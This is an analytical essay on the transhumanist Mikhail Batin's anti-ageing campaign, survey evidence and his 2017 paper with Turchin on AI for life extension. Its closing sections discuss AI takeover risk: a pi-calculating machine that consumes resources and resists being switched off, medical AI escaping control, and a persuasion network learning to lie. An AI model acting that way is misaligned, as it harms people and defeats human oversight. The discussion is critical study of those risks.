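# Mikhail Batin on artificial intelligence, superintelligence and radical life extension

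## Batin's career and his political campaign against ageing

Mikhail (Misha) Batin, born in 1972, is a Russian transhumanist and former regional politician who campaigns against death from ageing. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and Batin focuses on lifespan. He founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Russia and co-founded Open Longevity, a non-profit that he now runs from Los Angeles. He has also written about artificial intelligence, nearly always with the Russian futurist Alexey Turchin. They argue that AI will determine whether people now alive escape ageing or die in a global catastrophe. Batin's political campaign began before this joint work and mostly does not involve AI.

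Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond the present maximum, ideally without limit. A geroprotector is a drug or other treatment meant to slow ageing itself. The usual candidates are the diabetes medicine metformin and the immune suppressant rapamycin. Measuring a treatment's effect on human lifespan is slow, so researchers look for a biomarker of ageing, a measurement that predicts remaining life and should improve if ageing slows. Under the Gompertz law, an adult's yearly risk of death grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years in the figure Batin and Turchin use. A yearly risk $r$ becomes $r \cdot 2^{t/7}$ after $t$ years, so a 70-year-old's risk is roughly fifty times that of a 30-year-old. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year each year.

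Batin and Turchin define narrow AI as a system that beats people at one specific task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people, and human civilisation as a whole, in every respect.

### From Kostroma to Los Angeles

Batin trained as a social worker and went into business. In 2004 he won a seat in the regional parliament of Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, where he headed the committee on social policy. The next year he became chairman of the region's trade union federation. He traces his interest in ageing to this work. In *For prolonging life!*, an April 2014 interview with Gazeta.Ru, he says he saw that a new governor would not help many people in his region, because ageing had nearly killed them already.

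He started a Society for Life Extension in 2007. He started the Science for Life Extension Foundation in 2008, according to *Mikhail Batin*, a short profile on the longevity news site lifespan.io. The Foundation's most visible work was a series of conferences on the genetics of ageing and longevity. The second, in Moscow in April 2012, drew more than 250 researchers from 27 countries. Before the third, in Sochi in 2014, Batin told Gazeta.Ru that he wanted it to bring the fight against ageing into the scientific and public mainstream and help win recognition of ageing as a disease. He expected a turning point and hoped it would come that month.

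Open Longevity existed by 2017, although Batin dates its start to 2020 in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, an interview with lifespan.io. A 2018 paper describes work that it did in 2017, and *Mikhail Batin and the Open Longevity Project*, a post on the long-running longevity blog Fight Aging!, presents it as a Russian initiative a few months old, with Batin still head of the Foundation. It was then a patients' organisation whose members would volunteer for trials of possible geroprotectors under professional supervision and would own the data. It first planned to test a combination of statins and sartans, two common kinds of heart medicine. The 2020 date probably refers to its second start as an international organisation, since Batin mentions it while explaining why he wanted to work beyond Russia.

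Batin later founded Open Longevity with Anastasia Egorova to do both research and campaigning. It built Open Genes, a database of genes related to ageing, and paid for experiments on flies in Istanbul until the money ran out. Batin argued against escalation on Russian television before the invasion of Ukraine, and left for Los Angeles after the war began. He says he does not know when someone will find a cure for ageing, but he is sure it will happen in California.

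### Why he puts politics before results

Batin begins his case for politics with culture. People find some deaths appalling, such as a child's death, a murder or a road accident, but they regard death in old age as natural because the art and philosophy they grew up with present it that way. Researchers on ageing therefore learn to play down their aims. Cancer researchers say openly that they want to eradicate cancer, while Batin remembers a time when it took courage for a scientist even to mention life extension. Because researchers hardly dare to state their goal, they attract little money for it. They then get stuck, because funders want results before they pay, complain that the results come from animals, and will not pay for human data, which costs far more.

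Batin is horrified by how little money ageing research receives. In *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging*, he recalls reading that the team behind the Interventions Testing Program, an American programme that tests candidate life-extending drugs in mice, were glad of another half a million or million dollars. He thinks even five hundred million would be too little. He says, "Only political pressure can move things, and it has to come first."

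Batin's model is Mary Lasker, the American philanthropist who lobbied Washington for cancer research money so that serious research could begin. Her campaign is a good precedent for funding research ahead of results, but a weaker one for Batin, because voters already dreaded cancer and he first has to make them dread ageing. That may be why he spends so much effort on changing attitudes, and why his other model is Greenpeace, which he says became influential by doing crazy things. He has also called his group the Greta Thunberg of longevity. He sees the activists' role as drawing public attention so that scientists can get money and work in peace.

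For the same reason, Batin says "anti-death", while most people in the field prefer "healthy ageing" or "healthspan", the years a person spends in good health. Societies fight every other cause of death, including the separate diseases of old age, but make an exception for the ageing that underlies them, and he uses the blunt word to make that exception look strange. He counts malaria, hunger and road accidents as parts of the same fight and works on ageing because it kills the most people. The word also serves a tactical purpose, because he believes that someone has to disturb the peace and that an "unrelenting minority" starts every change in the world.

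*Building Support for the War Against Aging*, a longer interview that lifespan.io translated from the Russian magazine Republic, gives Batin's most explicit account of the steps that would lead to a cure for ageing. He assumes that a cure will take a very large international project. He thinks such a project needs a political decision, for instance by the European Union to expand its Horizon research programme, and that civic engagement would bring about that decision. He allows ten years to set the project up and ten more for its first results, which would then come in 2040–2045. Earlier, in Voice of Russia's *Extension of human life span is a political task* (2013), he had said that an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb or crewed space flight could defeat ageing in 20 years. Both are estimates of how long a project would take once somebody wanted it, and so far nobody has started one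 on that scale.

In both lifespan.io interviews, Batin names money and attitudes as the obstacles: a "Great Wall of Death" in human culture, no paid lobbyists, and investors who want a quick return. He does not list AI among the routes to a cure, although he also co-wrote a paper on AI as the way to end ageing. He mentions that forecasts for strong AI fall on the same dates as his own, 2040–2045, but does not elaborate. The closest he comes to giving AI a role is wishing for a self-learning social network that would get steadily better at persuading people.

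### Rallies, a party and a street survey

Batin had worked out most of his political programme by 2007. In *Лекарства от старости* ("Medicines Against Old Age"), he calls life extension a new national idea for Russia and argues that state bodies should be judged mainly by how long citizens live. He urges readers to press for a national programme on the mechanisms of ageing and to vote for candidates who support longer life in deeds as well as words. A bank helped to publish the book, and the bank's chairman used the preface to praise the health programmes of United Russia, the ruling party.

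Rallies and petitions followed, and Batin says they eventually won the regional government's support. He attributes the later failure to the change of regime. By his account, an activist could still make progress by rallying voters under what he calls "mild authoritarianism", but the authorities later crushed any genuine local initiative.

The most ambitious attempt was the Longevity Party. Ten people, including Batin, Turchin, Leonid Kaganov and Elena Milova, met in Moscow on 19 July 2012 to found it. A week later the activist Konovalenko (2012) set out its aims in *Russians Create the "Longevity Party"*. The party wanted people to be able to live as long as they liked while staying young and healthy, and it would press the authorities to fund the necessary research, including regenerative medicine, the genetics of ageing and computer models of biological processes. She called it "100% transhumanist".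 The full programme was unfinished, and to register the party, the founders still had to find at least two representatives in each of 42 regions and hold a founding congress.

They seem never to have got that far. When the lifespan.io interviewer later asked Batin whether he had tried to influence politics directly, he mentioned his seat in the Kostroma parliament but not the party. Fight Aging!'s *A Single-Issue Political Party for Longevity Science* (2012) had compared the plan to the Green and Pirate parties, which made single causes visible in Europe. By December, according to Fight Aging!'s *The International Longevity Alliance* (2012), similar initiatives in several EU countries had joined the Russian one under an umbrella organisation.

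The results of a German party suggest what registration alone might have brought. Activists founded the Party for Health Research in 2015, and its only demand was more public money for medicine against the diseases of old age. It got on the ballot and won about 0.1% of the vote in the federal elections of 2017 and 2021. A party that small can still use a campaign to reach people, but it doesn't have the votes to threaten a government, which Batin's theory requires it to do.

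Large sums have meanwhile arrived in Russia by a route Batin did not foresee. The Moscow Times (2026) put the budget of the state anti-ageing programme at more than 2 trillion rubles, about $26 billion. A source close to the Kremlin traced the programme to an "obsessive idea" of Mikhail Kovalchuk, an old ally of Vladimir Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre. Kovalchuk apparently secured the support that years of petitions had not. In the United States, Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, reports that the government health research agency ARPA-H gave $144 million in March 2026 to develop biomarkers of ageing and test drugs that might slow it. This is progress, but the sum is less than a third of the half-billion dollars that Batin thought too little for a single mouse programme.

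Say Forever is what remains of the mass campaign. At this recurring event, volunteers wearing "Say Forever" T-shirts or stickers stop strangers and ask how long they want to live. The organisers supply a script. A volunteer picks a park or a campus where people are not in a hurry and first asks whether the person would like to see the future in 300 years. The main question is how long they would want to live if scientists had an affordable therapy without side effects that kept them and their loved ones young and healthy for as long as they wished. The conversation can then turn to the longevity movement. Volunteers test a different hypothesis each month. One July they tested whether people who know about the field want longer lives, and in September whether curious people do.

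The survey has little value as research, because volunteers choose the place and the passers-by, and the opening question puts people in a futuristic mood before the main question. The organisers more or less concede this when they tell volunteers that the survey is "not just data collection but rather an outreach campaign". Its stated purpose is to create social demand for research.

### Does talk of immortality drive people away?

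Many of Batin's allies think his use of the word "immortality" does harm, because they fear it will make the public think of mad scientists and snake oil. Batin himself told Voice of Russia in 2013 that about 80% of people would say no to living forever.

Some of that refusal may come from how the question is asked. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025), which surveyed 8,750 adults, only 29% wanted to reach 100, a typical result when the question doesn't mention health. lifespan.io's slides *The universal human desire of ending age-related diseases* call "How long do you want to live?" the wrong question because people picture extra years of frailty. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested this by giving the same 1,000 people the choice under several conditions.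 When offered youth of mind only or of body only, 65.3% chose to die at 85, compared with about 20% when offered both.

That looks like a victory for better wording. Other surveys that promised health came out very differently.

| Survey | Respondents | Promise in the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levada Center, 2012, in lifespan.io's slides | 1,600 Russians | health and youth | 64% the natural span, 23% several times longer, 9% indefinitely |
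| Donner and colleagues, first sample | 1,000 Americans, online | youth of mind and body | 20% to 85, 37% to 120 or 150, 42% without limit |
| Donner and colleagues, second sample | 1,500 people, online | health | 74% to 120 or longer |
| Singapore, 2024 | 2,003 adults, at their doors | optimal health forever | about 65% to between 60 and 90, about 8% beyond 120 |

The Singapore figures come from *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Culture and the answer options may each explain part of the gap, since Donner and colleagues offered nothing below 85 and the Singapore team offered no "forever". But the Singapore sample was drawn more carefully, by address across the whole country, while the American respondents came from online panels. The second American sample also weakens the result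 from the first, because 57% wanted to reach 120 without any promise of health. The promise added 17 percentage points, far less than in the original test. Good wording raises support, but it does not reveal a hidden majority for unlimited life in every country.

Batin's answer to such polls, given to Gazeta.Ru, is that people want what others want, and that everyone would use a cure if one existed. Surveys give this some support. In a 2013 Pew survey cited by Donner and colleagues, 38% of Americans said they would want treatment to slow ageing, but 68% thought most other people would. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports a survey of 1,000 US adults that the firm FINN Partners conducted for National Geographic. Only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should try to treat, yet just over half would try at least one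 new longevity treatment after strong early trials. But Batin's answer undercuts his own strategy. He plans for people to march for a cure before it exists, and they will not do that if they will want it only once it exists.

One result of the Singapore survey should worry Batin more than the low numbers. How long people wanted to live was unrelated to whether they would take medicines such as metformin to stay healthy. Their willingness was related to worry about chronic disease, belief that the drugs work, fear of side effects and ethical doubts. Taking a pill differs from backing a research budget, but the finding suggests that the Say Forever question appeals to the wrong motive.

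American polls on the research itself show a similar pattern. A4LI (2025), an advocacy group, asked 755 registered voters about research that treats cellular ageing to prevent or reverse disease, and 80% were in favour. The wording favoured the research, since the question began by telling voters that ageing cells are the root of nine of the ten leading causes of death. In the National Geographic survey that McKeever describes, 62% said that governments should not fund longevity research until everyone has basic healthcare. Even so, the more favourable result came from a question about heart disease and Alzheimer's that did not mention living forever.

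Presenting life extension in radical terms may reduce support only modestly. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues gave 5,556 Americans randomly varied descriptions of such technologies. Calling a technology an enhancement instead of a way to restore lost function cut the share who would adopt it by about five percentage points, as much as a severe set of side effects did. They did not test life extension specifically, and "enhancement" is a milder word than "immortality".

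Batin expects a loud minority to shift what everyone else finds reasonable, even if most passers-by disagree with it, so that a request for a billion dollars for "healthy ageing" sounds moderate. None of these surveys tests that claim. He can point to a newer group, the American Vitalists, who are as openly hostile to death as he is and have begun to help shape state laws that widen access to experimental treatments. His own record in Russia counts against him, because some fifteen years of plain speaking produced no mass movement there, though repression makes that a poor test. When the lifespan.io interviewer asked whether his theory might be wrong, Batin called it a good question and said that the field needs social experiments. Say Forever could run one cheaply by having volunteers open a random half of their conversations with immortality and the other half with Alzheimer's disease,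 then ask everyone whether the government should spend more on research into ageing.

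## How the 2017 paper expects AI to end ageing

Batin's political campaign asks governments to pay for a vast research project, and his joint work with Turchin relies on AI to do much of that research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), Batin, Turchin and colleagues argue that AI will do more than any other known means to bring people now alive to longevity escape velocity. Their co-authors were Sergey Markov; Alisa Zhila, who worked at IBM Watson; and David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes. Together they examine narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence in turn, looking for the uses that would add the most years of life. In their view, earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom had gone straight to superintelligence, which would do little for people who die before it arrives.

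Batin and colleagues consider two timetables. If AGI arrives within two decades of the paper, by about 2037, most people living today will be able to use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely, and slow research on geroprotectors will be obsolete before it produces results. If AGI arrives only by the end of the century, most of them will die first unless a huge effort with intermediate treatments keeps them alive until then. A survey of AI researchers cited in the paper gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062, when someone aged 40 in 2017 would be 85. Batin and colleagues don't claim to know which timetable is right. They in effect treat working on geroprotectors now as insurance, since the work is mostly wasted if AGI comes early but determines who survives if it comes late.

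### From drug discovery to artificial bodies

Narrow AI would search for biomarkers of ageing and combinations of geroprotectors, and would tailor treatment to the individual. Batin and colleagues want to use it against ageing because a cure for a rare disease or a late-stage cancer adds little to average lifespan, while more than three-quarters of deaths happen at 65 or older.

A useful biomarker has to do more than track age. High blood pressure contributes to deaths, whereas grey hair tracks age but dyeing it does not prolong life. Batin and colleagues doubt that a single number is enough. They suggest giving a machine-learning system many body measurements and letting it find the groups that change together with age. The data could come from wearable devices and from collections such as Biobank, to which half a million older British people have given blood and health records.

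The 2017 paper also treats personal therapy as an information problem. In an old-fashioned consultation, the doctor learned "just a few bytes" about the patient, such as complaints, temperature and blood pressure. A sequenced genome, which cost about $1,000 by 2016, adds gigabytes, as do detailed blood tests and constant monitoring. AI would use these data to model the patient's body and calculate a treatment from the model.

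At the next stage, AGI would take over the doctor's job. A personal robot physician would monitor a person's biomarkers all day, work out the best drugs, order them and remind the patient to take them. Other systems would form hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories. Home robots would record how patients respond, which should make clinical trials much cheaper. Implants would let a computer read information from the immune system and send it new instructions. Tiny machines or reprogrammed cells in the blood would at first only detect disease, later kill bacteria and cancer cells, and eventually repair the whole body continuously. Batin and colleagues would also connect people's brains to each other and to AI in what they call the Upgrade Net, partly because they think it would make superintelligence safer.

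Replacing the body's cells with machines would probably require superintelligence. A doctor would inject a single self-replicating nanorobot, and within hours or weeks its copies would replace the cells, perhaps sparing the neurons that produce personal experience. The new body would continually repair itself to match its original design. People could also move their minds into computers and keep backups. A superintelligence could reconstruct the dead, first from frozen brains and the records they left behind, and eventually by simulating the past to recover everyone who ever lived.

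The paper's Plan A is for people to survive until the treatments arrive. The first fallback, Plan B, is cryonics, in which a company freezes a person after death in the hope of reviving them later. Narrow AI would help by warning the company, through a wearable device, that a customer is about to die. Plan C is digital immortality, in which people save their DNA, video recordings and social-media posts so that a future AI can rebuild them.

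The evidence quickly becomes weaker further along this path. For superintelligence, Batin and colleagues cite futurists, and they say that such a system is unpredictable by definition. Plan C has a separate problem if consciousness depends on more than information. They allow that it might, and suggest an unbroken chain of cause and effect as one possibility, but conclude that a transfer to a new carrier would still be possible with the right kind of computer. That may be true for someone whose brain a surgeon replaces bit by bit, but someone rebuilt from old videos would be only a very good copy, because death would have broken the chain.

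### How fast treatments would have to improve

To show what is at stake, Batin and colleagues calculate how long people would live if they did not age. They take the lowest yearly risk of death in the American life table, 0.000084 for ten-year-old girls, assume that it never rises, and get a life expectancy of 5,925 years. This figure is too low. With a constant yearly risk $r$, the share of people still alive after $t$ years is about $e^{-rt}$, so mean life is $1/r$, about 11,900 years, and the median is $\ln 2/r$, about 8,250 years. About 61% of people would still be alive at 5,925 years. The printed figure may be a slip for 5,952, half the mean, but there is no reason to halve the mean.

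The error doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion, which is only that ageless people could live for hundreds of years. The choice of ten-year-old girls is more questionable, because they don't drive or do dangerous jobs. But even at ten times their risk of death, the mean lifespan would be about 1,190 years.

A second calculation matters more, because it supports the claim that AI can end ageing in time. Batin and colleagues note that AI's abilities are doubling every year, while a person's risk of death doubles only every seven years, and suggest that the growth in AI might offset the growth in risk. The two quantities have no common unit. The AI figure refers to progress on tasks such as speech recognition and understanding text, and nobody knows how many lives a doubling in those abilities would save.

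The Gompertz law alone determines what therapy would have to achieve. If the untreated risk of death grows as $2^{t/7}$, doubling every seven years, a drug that permanently halved it would offset only seven years of ageing. To hold a person's risk constant, treatment must multiply it by $2^{-1/7} \approx 0.906$ each year, a cut of about 9.4% on top of all the earlier cuts. After ten years the treatments together must remove 63% of the risk the person would otherwise face, and after twenty years 86%.

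So narrow AI would have to produce a steady stream of treatments whose benefits add up. Batin and colleagues qualify their comparison by saying that AI progress may level off and that medicine may take decades to adopt what laboratories already have.

### Searching for drug combinations

Most drugs that lengthen a mouse's life add only 10–15%, and Batin and colleagues guess that the same drugs would add about 5% in people. They therefore hope to combine drugs, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Each drug is either included or left out, so $n$ drugs give $2^n$ combinations, counting the one with no drugs. With one possible dose of each drug, ten drugs give 1,024 combinations and twenty give 1,048,576. With three possible doses of each, ten drugs give $4^{10}$ combinations, which is also over a million.

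Batin and colleagues would begin with pairs, and there are far fewer of those: $n(n-1)/2$, or 45 for ten drugs and 190 for twenty. A recent mouse trial helps to put a price on this. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes a test of four treatments on 1,000 mice, in ten groups of each sex, or about 50 mice to a group. The foundation puts its next trial, with 2,000 mice, at $5 million, which is $2,500 a mouse. At that price and group size, and leaving out the untreated controls, the bill would look roughly like this:

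| Mixes to test | Number | Mice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 10 drugs | 45 | 4,500 | $11 million |
| All pairs of 20 drugs | 190 | 19,000 | $48 million |
| Every mix of 10 drugs | 1,024 | 102,400 | $256 million |
| Every mix of 20 drugs | 1,048,576 | 105 million | $262 billion |

Testing every pair of twenty drugs would cost about a tenth of the half-billion dollars that Batin called too little for a single mouse programme. The obstacle to testing pairs is therefore money, and a clever search algorithm is needed only for larger mixes and for finding the right doses.

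Batin and colleagues model that search on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Go has too many possible games to check them all, so AlphaGo used a neural network, trained on earlier games, to pick out the moves worth examining. Similarly, a network could learn from past drug experiments and the chemistry of each drug to predict which untested mixes look best, and only those would go to the laboratory. The task is to find the doses $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{10})$ that minimise some measure of ageing $f(x)$.

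The trouble with the analogy is that finding $f(x)$ takes so long. A computer can play Go against itself millions of times, and the rules determine the winner. A lifespan experiment in mice takes two or three years, so ten successive rounds would take more than twenty. In people, a single experiment would take decades. The search only becomes practical if researchers can measure a biomarker instead of waiting for death, but to trust a biomarker they must first show in lifespan experiments that treatments which improve it also lengthen life. Batin and colleagues hope to discover biomarkers while testing the drugs, which is sensible, but the first rounds would still be slow.

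The LEV Foundation's trial shows how early results can mislead. Female mice that received three of the treatments (a drug against worn-out cells, a gene therapy and a stem-cell transplant) but no rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for a year, but their survival then fell to match that of the controls. An algorithm that scored the treatments at twelve months would have favoured similar combinations. Batin seems to accept that no substitute for measuring lifespan is good enough yet. *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions* (2024), a review he co-wrote with Panchin, Ogmen and others, still treats longer life as the most reliable test of a treatment.

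It is also unclear how often combinations work. The 2017 paper refers to promising mouse studies in which effects multiplied, but the study it cites, on the compound NDGA and aspirin, is weak support. A later paper on the same compound, *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist*, describes the earlier work as a test of NDGA by itself, which lengthened median life by 12% in males and had no effect in females. In genetic experiments, according to *SynergyAge, a curated database for synergistic and antagonistic interactions of longevity-associated genes*, changing two or more such genes at once usually lengthens life by less than their separate effects would suggest, and only a minority of combinations do better. Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* says that most treatments that alter metabolism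 also interfere with one another.

Well-chosen pairs of drugs have done better. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, gave mice rapamycin, the cancer drug trametinib, or both from the age of six months, with about 100 to 120 animals of each sex in every group. Trametinib alone lengthened median life by 7.2% in females and 10.2% in males, and rapamycin alone by about 17% in both. Together they lengthened it by 34.9% in females and 27.4% in males. This is the best support so far for Batin's bet on combinations, though the team did not use an AI search to find the pair. They chose the drugs because they block different branches of the same nutrient-sensing network and had already worked together in flies.

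The LEV Foundation had less success with its four treatments and calls the outcome a "qualified win". It aimed to add a year to both mean and maximum lifespan. Mean lifespan rose, but the oldest mice did not live radically longer. In females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together, while in males the full combination did better for most of the trial.

### Open Genes and the flies in Istanbul

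Batin's work on combinations started with genes. He says in *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging* that before choosing what to combine, researchers need to know the targets, how they act, and what to switch on or off in which tissues. Open Longevity built the Open Genes database for this purpose. *Open Genes* (Rafikova, Nemirovich-Danchenko and colleagues, 2023), with Batin as last author, reports that the team read more than 1,700 publications and recorded 2,402 genes with some link to ageing. *Human Ageing Genomic Resources* describes an older database that lists 307 human genes.

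The number is larger mostly because Open Genes has looser entry criteria. It includes any gene that meets at least one of twelve criteria, such as a change in activity with age. The team then sorts the genes into five levels of confidence. Only 25 reach the top level, which requires both that altering the gene has lengthened life in mammals and that variants of it are associated with long life in people. This excludes FOXO3 and APOE, which many human studies link to longevity, because nobody has shown that altering them makes a mammal live longer.

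The database records up to 35 facts about each lifespan experiment, and much of its value lies in that detail. The median lifespan of untreated mice of one common strain ranges from just over 500 days to more than 900, depending on the laboratory. A treatment that adds 30% to the lifespan of short-lived mice may therefore only bring them up to normal. An AI trained on the percentages alone would mistake this for an extension of normal lifespan.

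An outside team has since used the database as Batin intended. In *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging*, Gross, Ehlert and colleagues (2026) placed the genes on a map of how human proteins bind to each other and measured how close the targets of 6,442 existing compounds lie to them. They then checked whether each drug pushes the activity of those genes towards a younger or an older pattern. They tested the method on drugs that the American Interventions Testing Program had already tried in mice. It picked out all eight life-extending drugs for which they had enough data, but also three of the seven that had not extended life.

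Those numbers are tiny, and the failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 10% to 82%. If the measured rates are right, the method is a useful first filter. If 5 drugs in 100 really lengthen life, it would flag those 5 and about 41 useless ones, leaving researchers with 46 drugs to test instead of 100. For this test, Gross and colleagues also had to drop the genes in the three lowest confidence levels because they added too much noise.

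Batin went on to test combinations himself through Open Longevity, which paid a laboratory in Istanbul for a year's work on fruit flies with four genes switched on or off in different combinations. He compared the project to the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey's work on mice, but with a far smaller budget. Breeding the fly lines took up much of the time. Batin spoke of preliminary results before the money ran out, but did not say what they were. The 25 best-supported genes in his own database allow 12,650 different sets of four, so even a finished experiment would have tested only a very small fraction of them. In their 2024 review, Panchin and colleagues call combination therapy "as promising as it is understudied".

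### What AI had done for ageing research by 2026

AI is now fairly good at finding drugs that extend the lives of worms. Perhaps the most striking result comes from Gero, one of the companies named in the 2017 paper. In *AI‐Driven Identification of Exceptionally Efficacious Polypharmacological Compounds*, Avchaciov, Clay and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to look for single molecules that act on several receptors at once, as a way to get a drug combination into one pill. Of 22 compounds they tested, 16 lengthened the lives of the worm *C. elegans*, the best by 74%, compared with an average of about 19% for known geroprotectors. *Predicting and finding geroprotective compounds through modulating conserved longevity–associated aging modules* reports ten more successes in worms, with compounds that a model had predicted from changes in gene activity.

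A substitute measure for lifespan also works best in worms. In *Geroprotective drug discovery with an AI-enabled assay for heat resistance*, Hodder, Nunes and colleagues (2026) used AI to judge from a worm's posture whether it had survived heat stress, and screened 2,782 approved drugs this way. They found 31 that made worms more resistant to heat, and many of these also lengthened the worms' lives, which the team could check quickly because worms live for only a few weeks. Avchaciov and colleagues say that no other laboratory animal has enough drug data to train a model like theirs, and that their network tends to favour molecules similar to those in its training data. Neither problem will resolve itself in mammals, where each new data point takes years to collect.

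In people, progress has come against particular diseases. Insilico Medicine, which the 2017 paper mentions in one sentence, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mainly affects older people. Xu, Ren and colleagues tested it on 71 patients and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that lung capacity rose slightly at the highest dose and fell on placebo. The trial was small and covered one disease, but it shows that a drug found by AI can reach patients, which was still a promise in 2017.

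Ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood tests, have multiplied as well. In 2017 Batin and colleagues knew of only one attempt to find biomarkers of ageing with AI. Part of Wilczok's (2025) review, *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research*, covers clocks that use deep learning. But a clock can estimate age accurately and still fail to show whether a treated person will live longer, and the American agency ARPA-H was still funding the development of biomarkers in 2026.

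Batin and colleagues did less well in picking companies, although they warned that most start-ups vanish within a few years. They gave IBM's Watson more space than almost any other project and praised the accuracy of its cancer adviser. IBM sold most of Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm in 2022. Babylon Health, whose app was supposed to help make medical advice cheap, collapsed in 2023. Both cases fit the paper's warning that medicine adopts AI slowly. Batin and colleagues blamed this on poor data, regulation and insurance, and pointed out that a computer program could already diagnose better than doctors in 1979.

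General-purpose AI has advanced faster than the stages set out in the 2017 paper. Batin and his colleagues expected specialised systems to design molecules, and "artificial scientists" to arrive only with AGI. By late 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins with some help from specialised ones. This makes the early timetable look more likely than it did in 2017. It also means that candidate drugs are becoming easy to design, while the experiments needed to test them remain slow.

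Rapamycin shows how slow it is to test drugs against ageing. It is among the best-supported geroprotectors in mice, and its effects add to those of several other drugs, according to the review *Bench to bedside*. A trial in pet dogs, which compares rapamycin alone with a placebo, had enrolled 158 animals by 2025. It will run for about three years and has no results yet.

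## Batin and Turchin on the danger of superintelligence

If drug trials stay this slow, much of the extra life that Batin and Turchin hope for will have to come from superintelligence, which they have long thought could also kill everyone. In *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), a Russian book subtitled *Immortality or Global Catastrophe*, they argue that technical progress leads to one or the other, and that humanity may settle which this century. They hold every reader partly responsible for the choice. They consider self-improving AI the main question of futurology because it could bring about either outcome.

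They call the central difficulty the friendliness problem, which is how to give a superhuman AI goals that serve people and stay fixed while it improves itself. Its makers could choose the wrong goal. Even if they choose the right one, the AI could later lose it, because it keeps rewriting its own program and each rewrite could change what the goal means.

The best-known rules for safe machines are the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. His robots must not harm a human being or let one come to harm. They must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and protect themselves unless that would break the other rules. Batin and Turchin think these laws fail because nobody has defined "harm" and "good" for a machine. A robot that counts every cut as harm would stop a surgical operation, and one that may cut for the patient's good would need to know what is good for people. The rule against letting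 people come to harm is even worse, since a robot that took it literally would have to stop them from smoking, climbing mountains and having children.

A goal that does not mention people can be just as dangerous. In the book's example, a machine destroys humanity in order to calculate pi. The digits of pi never end, so more computing power would always give the machine more digits. If it were powerful enough, it would have a use for all the matter and energy it could reach, including whatever people need to live, and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The example illustrates what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, making a machine more intelligent would not by itself make it kind.

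Batin and Turchin consider three final outcomes and prefer the one in which people join into a single intellect. Its appeal is that nobody would have to write down human values for a machine, because the people who joined would bring their own. The Upgrade Net in the 2017 paper is a more detailed version of this idea.

### Why medical AI might be safer

By 2017 Batin and Turchin were recommending AI as the best way to defeat ageing, which seems to conflict with a warning that AI might end the world. Batin and colleagues try to resolve this conflict in a paper, where they expect medical AI to offset at least part of the existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Turchin, summarising the paper, presented it as a way to reconcile transhumanists who want to invest in life extension with those who want to build an AI with safe goals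 and let it solve everything else, including death.

Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI keeps the values of the people who make it.
2. Medicine aims to preserve human life, while military AI generally aims to destroy it.
3. Medical brain implants will draw people into AI as it develops, so their values will become the values of the whole system.
4. An AI made of uploaded human minds is less likely to improve itself suddenly and without limit, because a copied brain is complex and opaque.

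Batin and colleagues hedge much of this. They only assume that an AI keeps its makers' values, and they say that medical AI may be safer than military AI if the orthogonality thesis "has some exceptions". They also give two reasons why medical AI could be more dangerous. Work on brain implants may lead to AI modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers dangerous. People may also control medical AI less tightly than military AI, so it could escape and begin explosive self-improvement. They say that AI safety as a whole is beyond the scope of their paper. In the abstract, however, they state without qualification that medical AI's values are "focused on human benefit".

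Denkenberger later clarified that he meant an AGI that grows out of narrow medical AI is likely to be safer than one that grows out of a military, another government agency, a private company or an open project. This claim is easier to defend because it only requires medical AI to be less dangerous than the alternatives. But the categories overlap. Gero, Insilico Medicine and IBM's Watson, all examples from the paper, were medical AI and also belonged to private companies. If the need for profit makes a company's AI dangerous, the same danger applies to companies that sell medicine.

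The premise about uploaded minds is much less convincing now. Large neural networks are also complex and opaque, yet companies improve them every few months without understanding in detail how they work. An uploaded mind could also gain power in simpler ways than redesigning itself. It could run on faster computers or make a thousand copies of itself, and neither would require anyone to understand the brain.

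### Whether medical work gives an AI good values

The pi example also applies to a machine whose goal is to keep patients alive. Once it had cured ageing, most remaining deaths would come from accidents, violence and infections. To prevent those, it would have reason to ban cars and mountaineering, and eventually to keep everyone sedated in a safe room. If it counted deaths in the whole population, it could also reduce them by preventing births. Doctors don't do these things, because they care about much besides survival, most of which nobody has written down. The premise that medicine aims to preserve life is true of doctors, but a machine would have only those of their aims that its makers managed to give it.

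The self-learning social network that Batin wants to use to persuade people would have this problem on a small scale. If it measured success by the number of people it convinced, it would learn to use lies and flattery wherever they worked. A rule against lying would require Batin to define a lie precisely enough for a machine, just as Asimov would have had to define harm.

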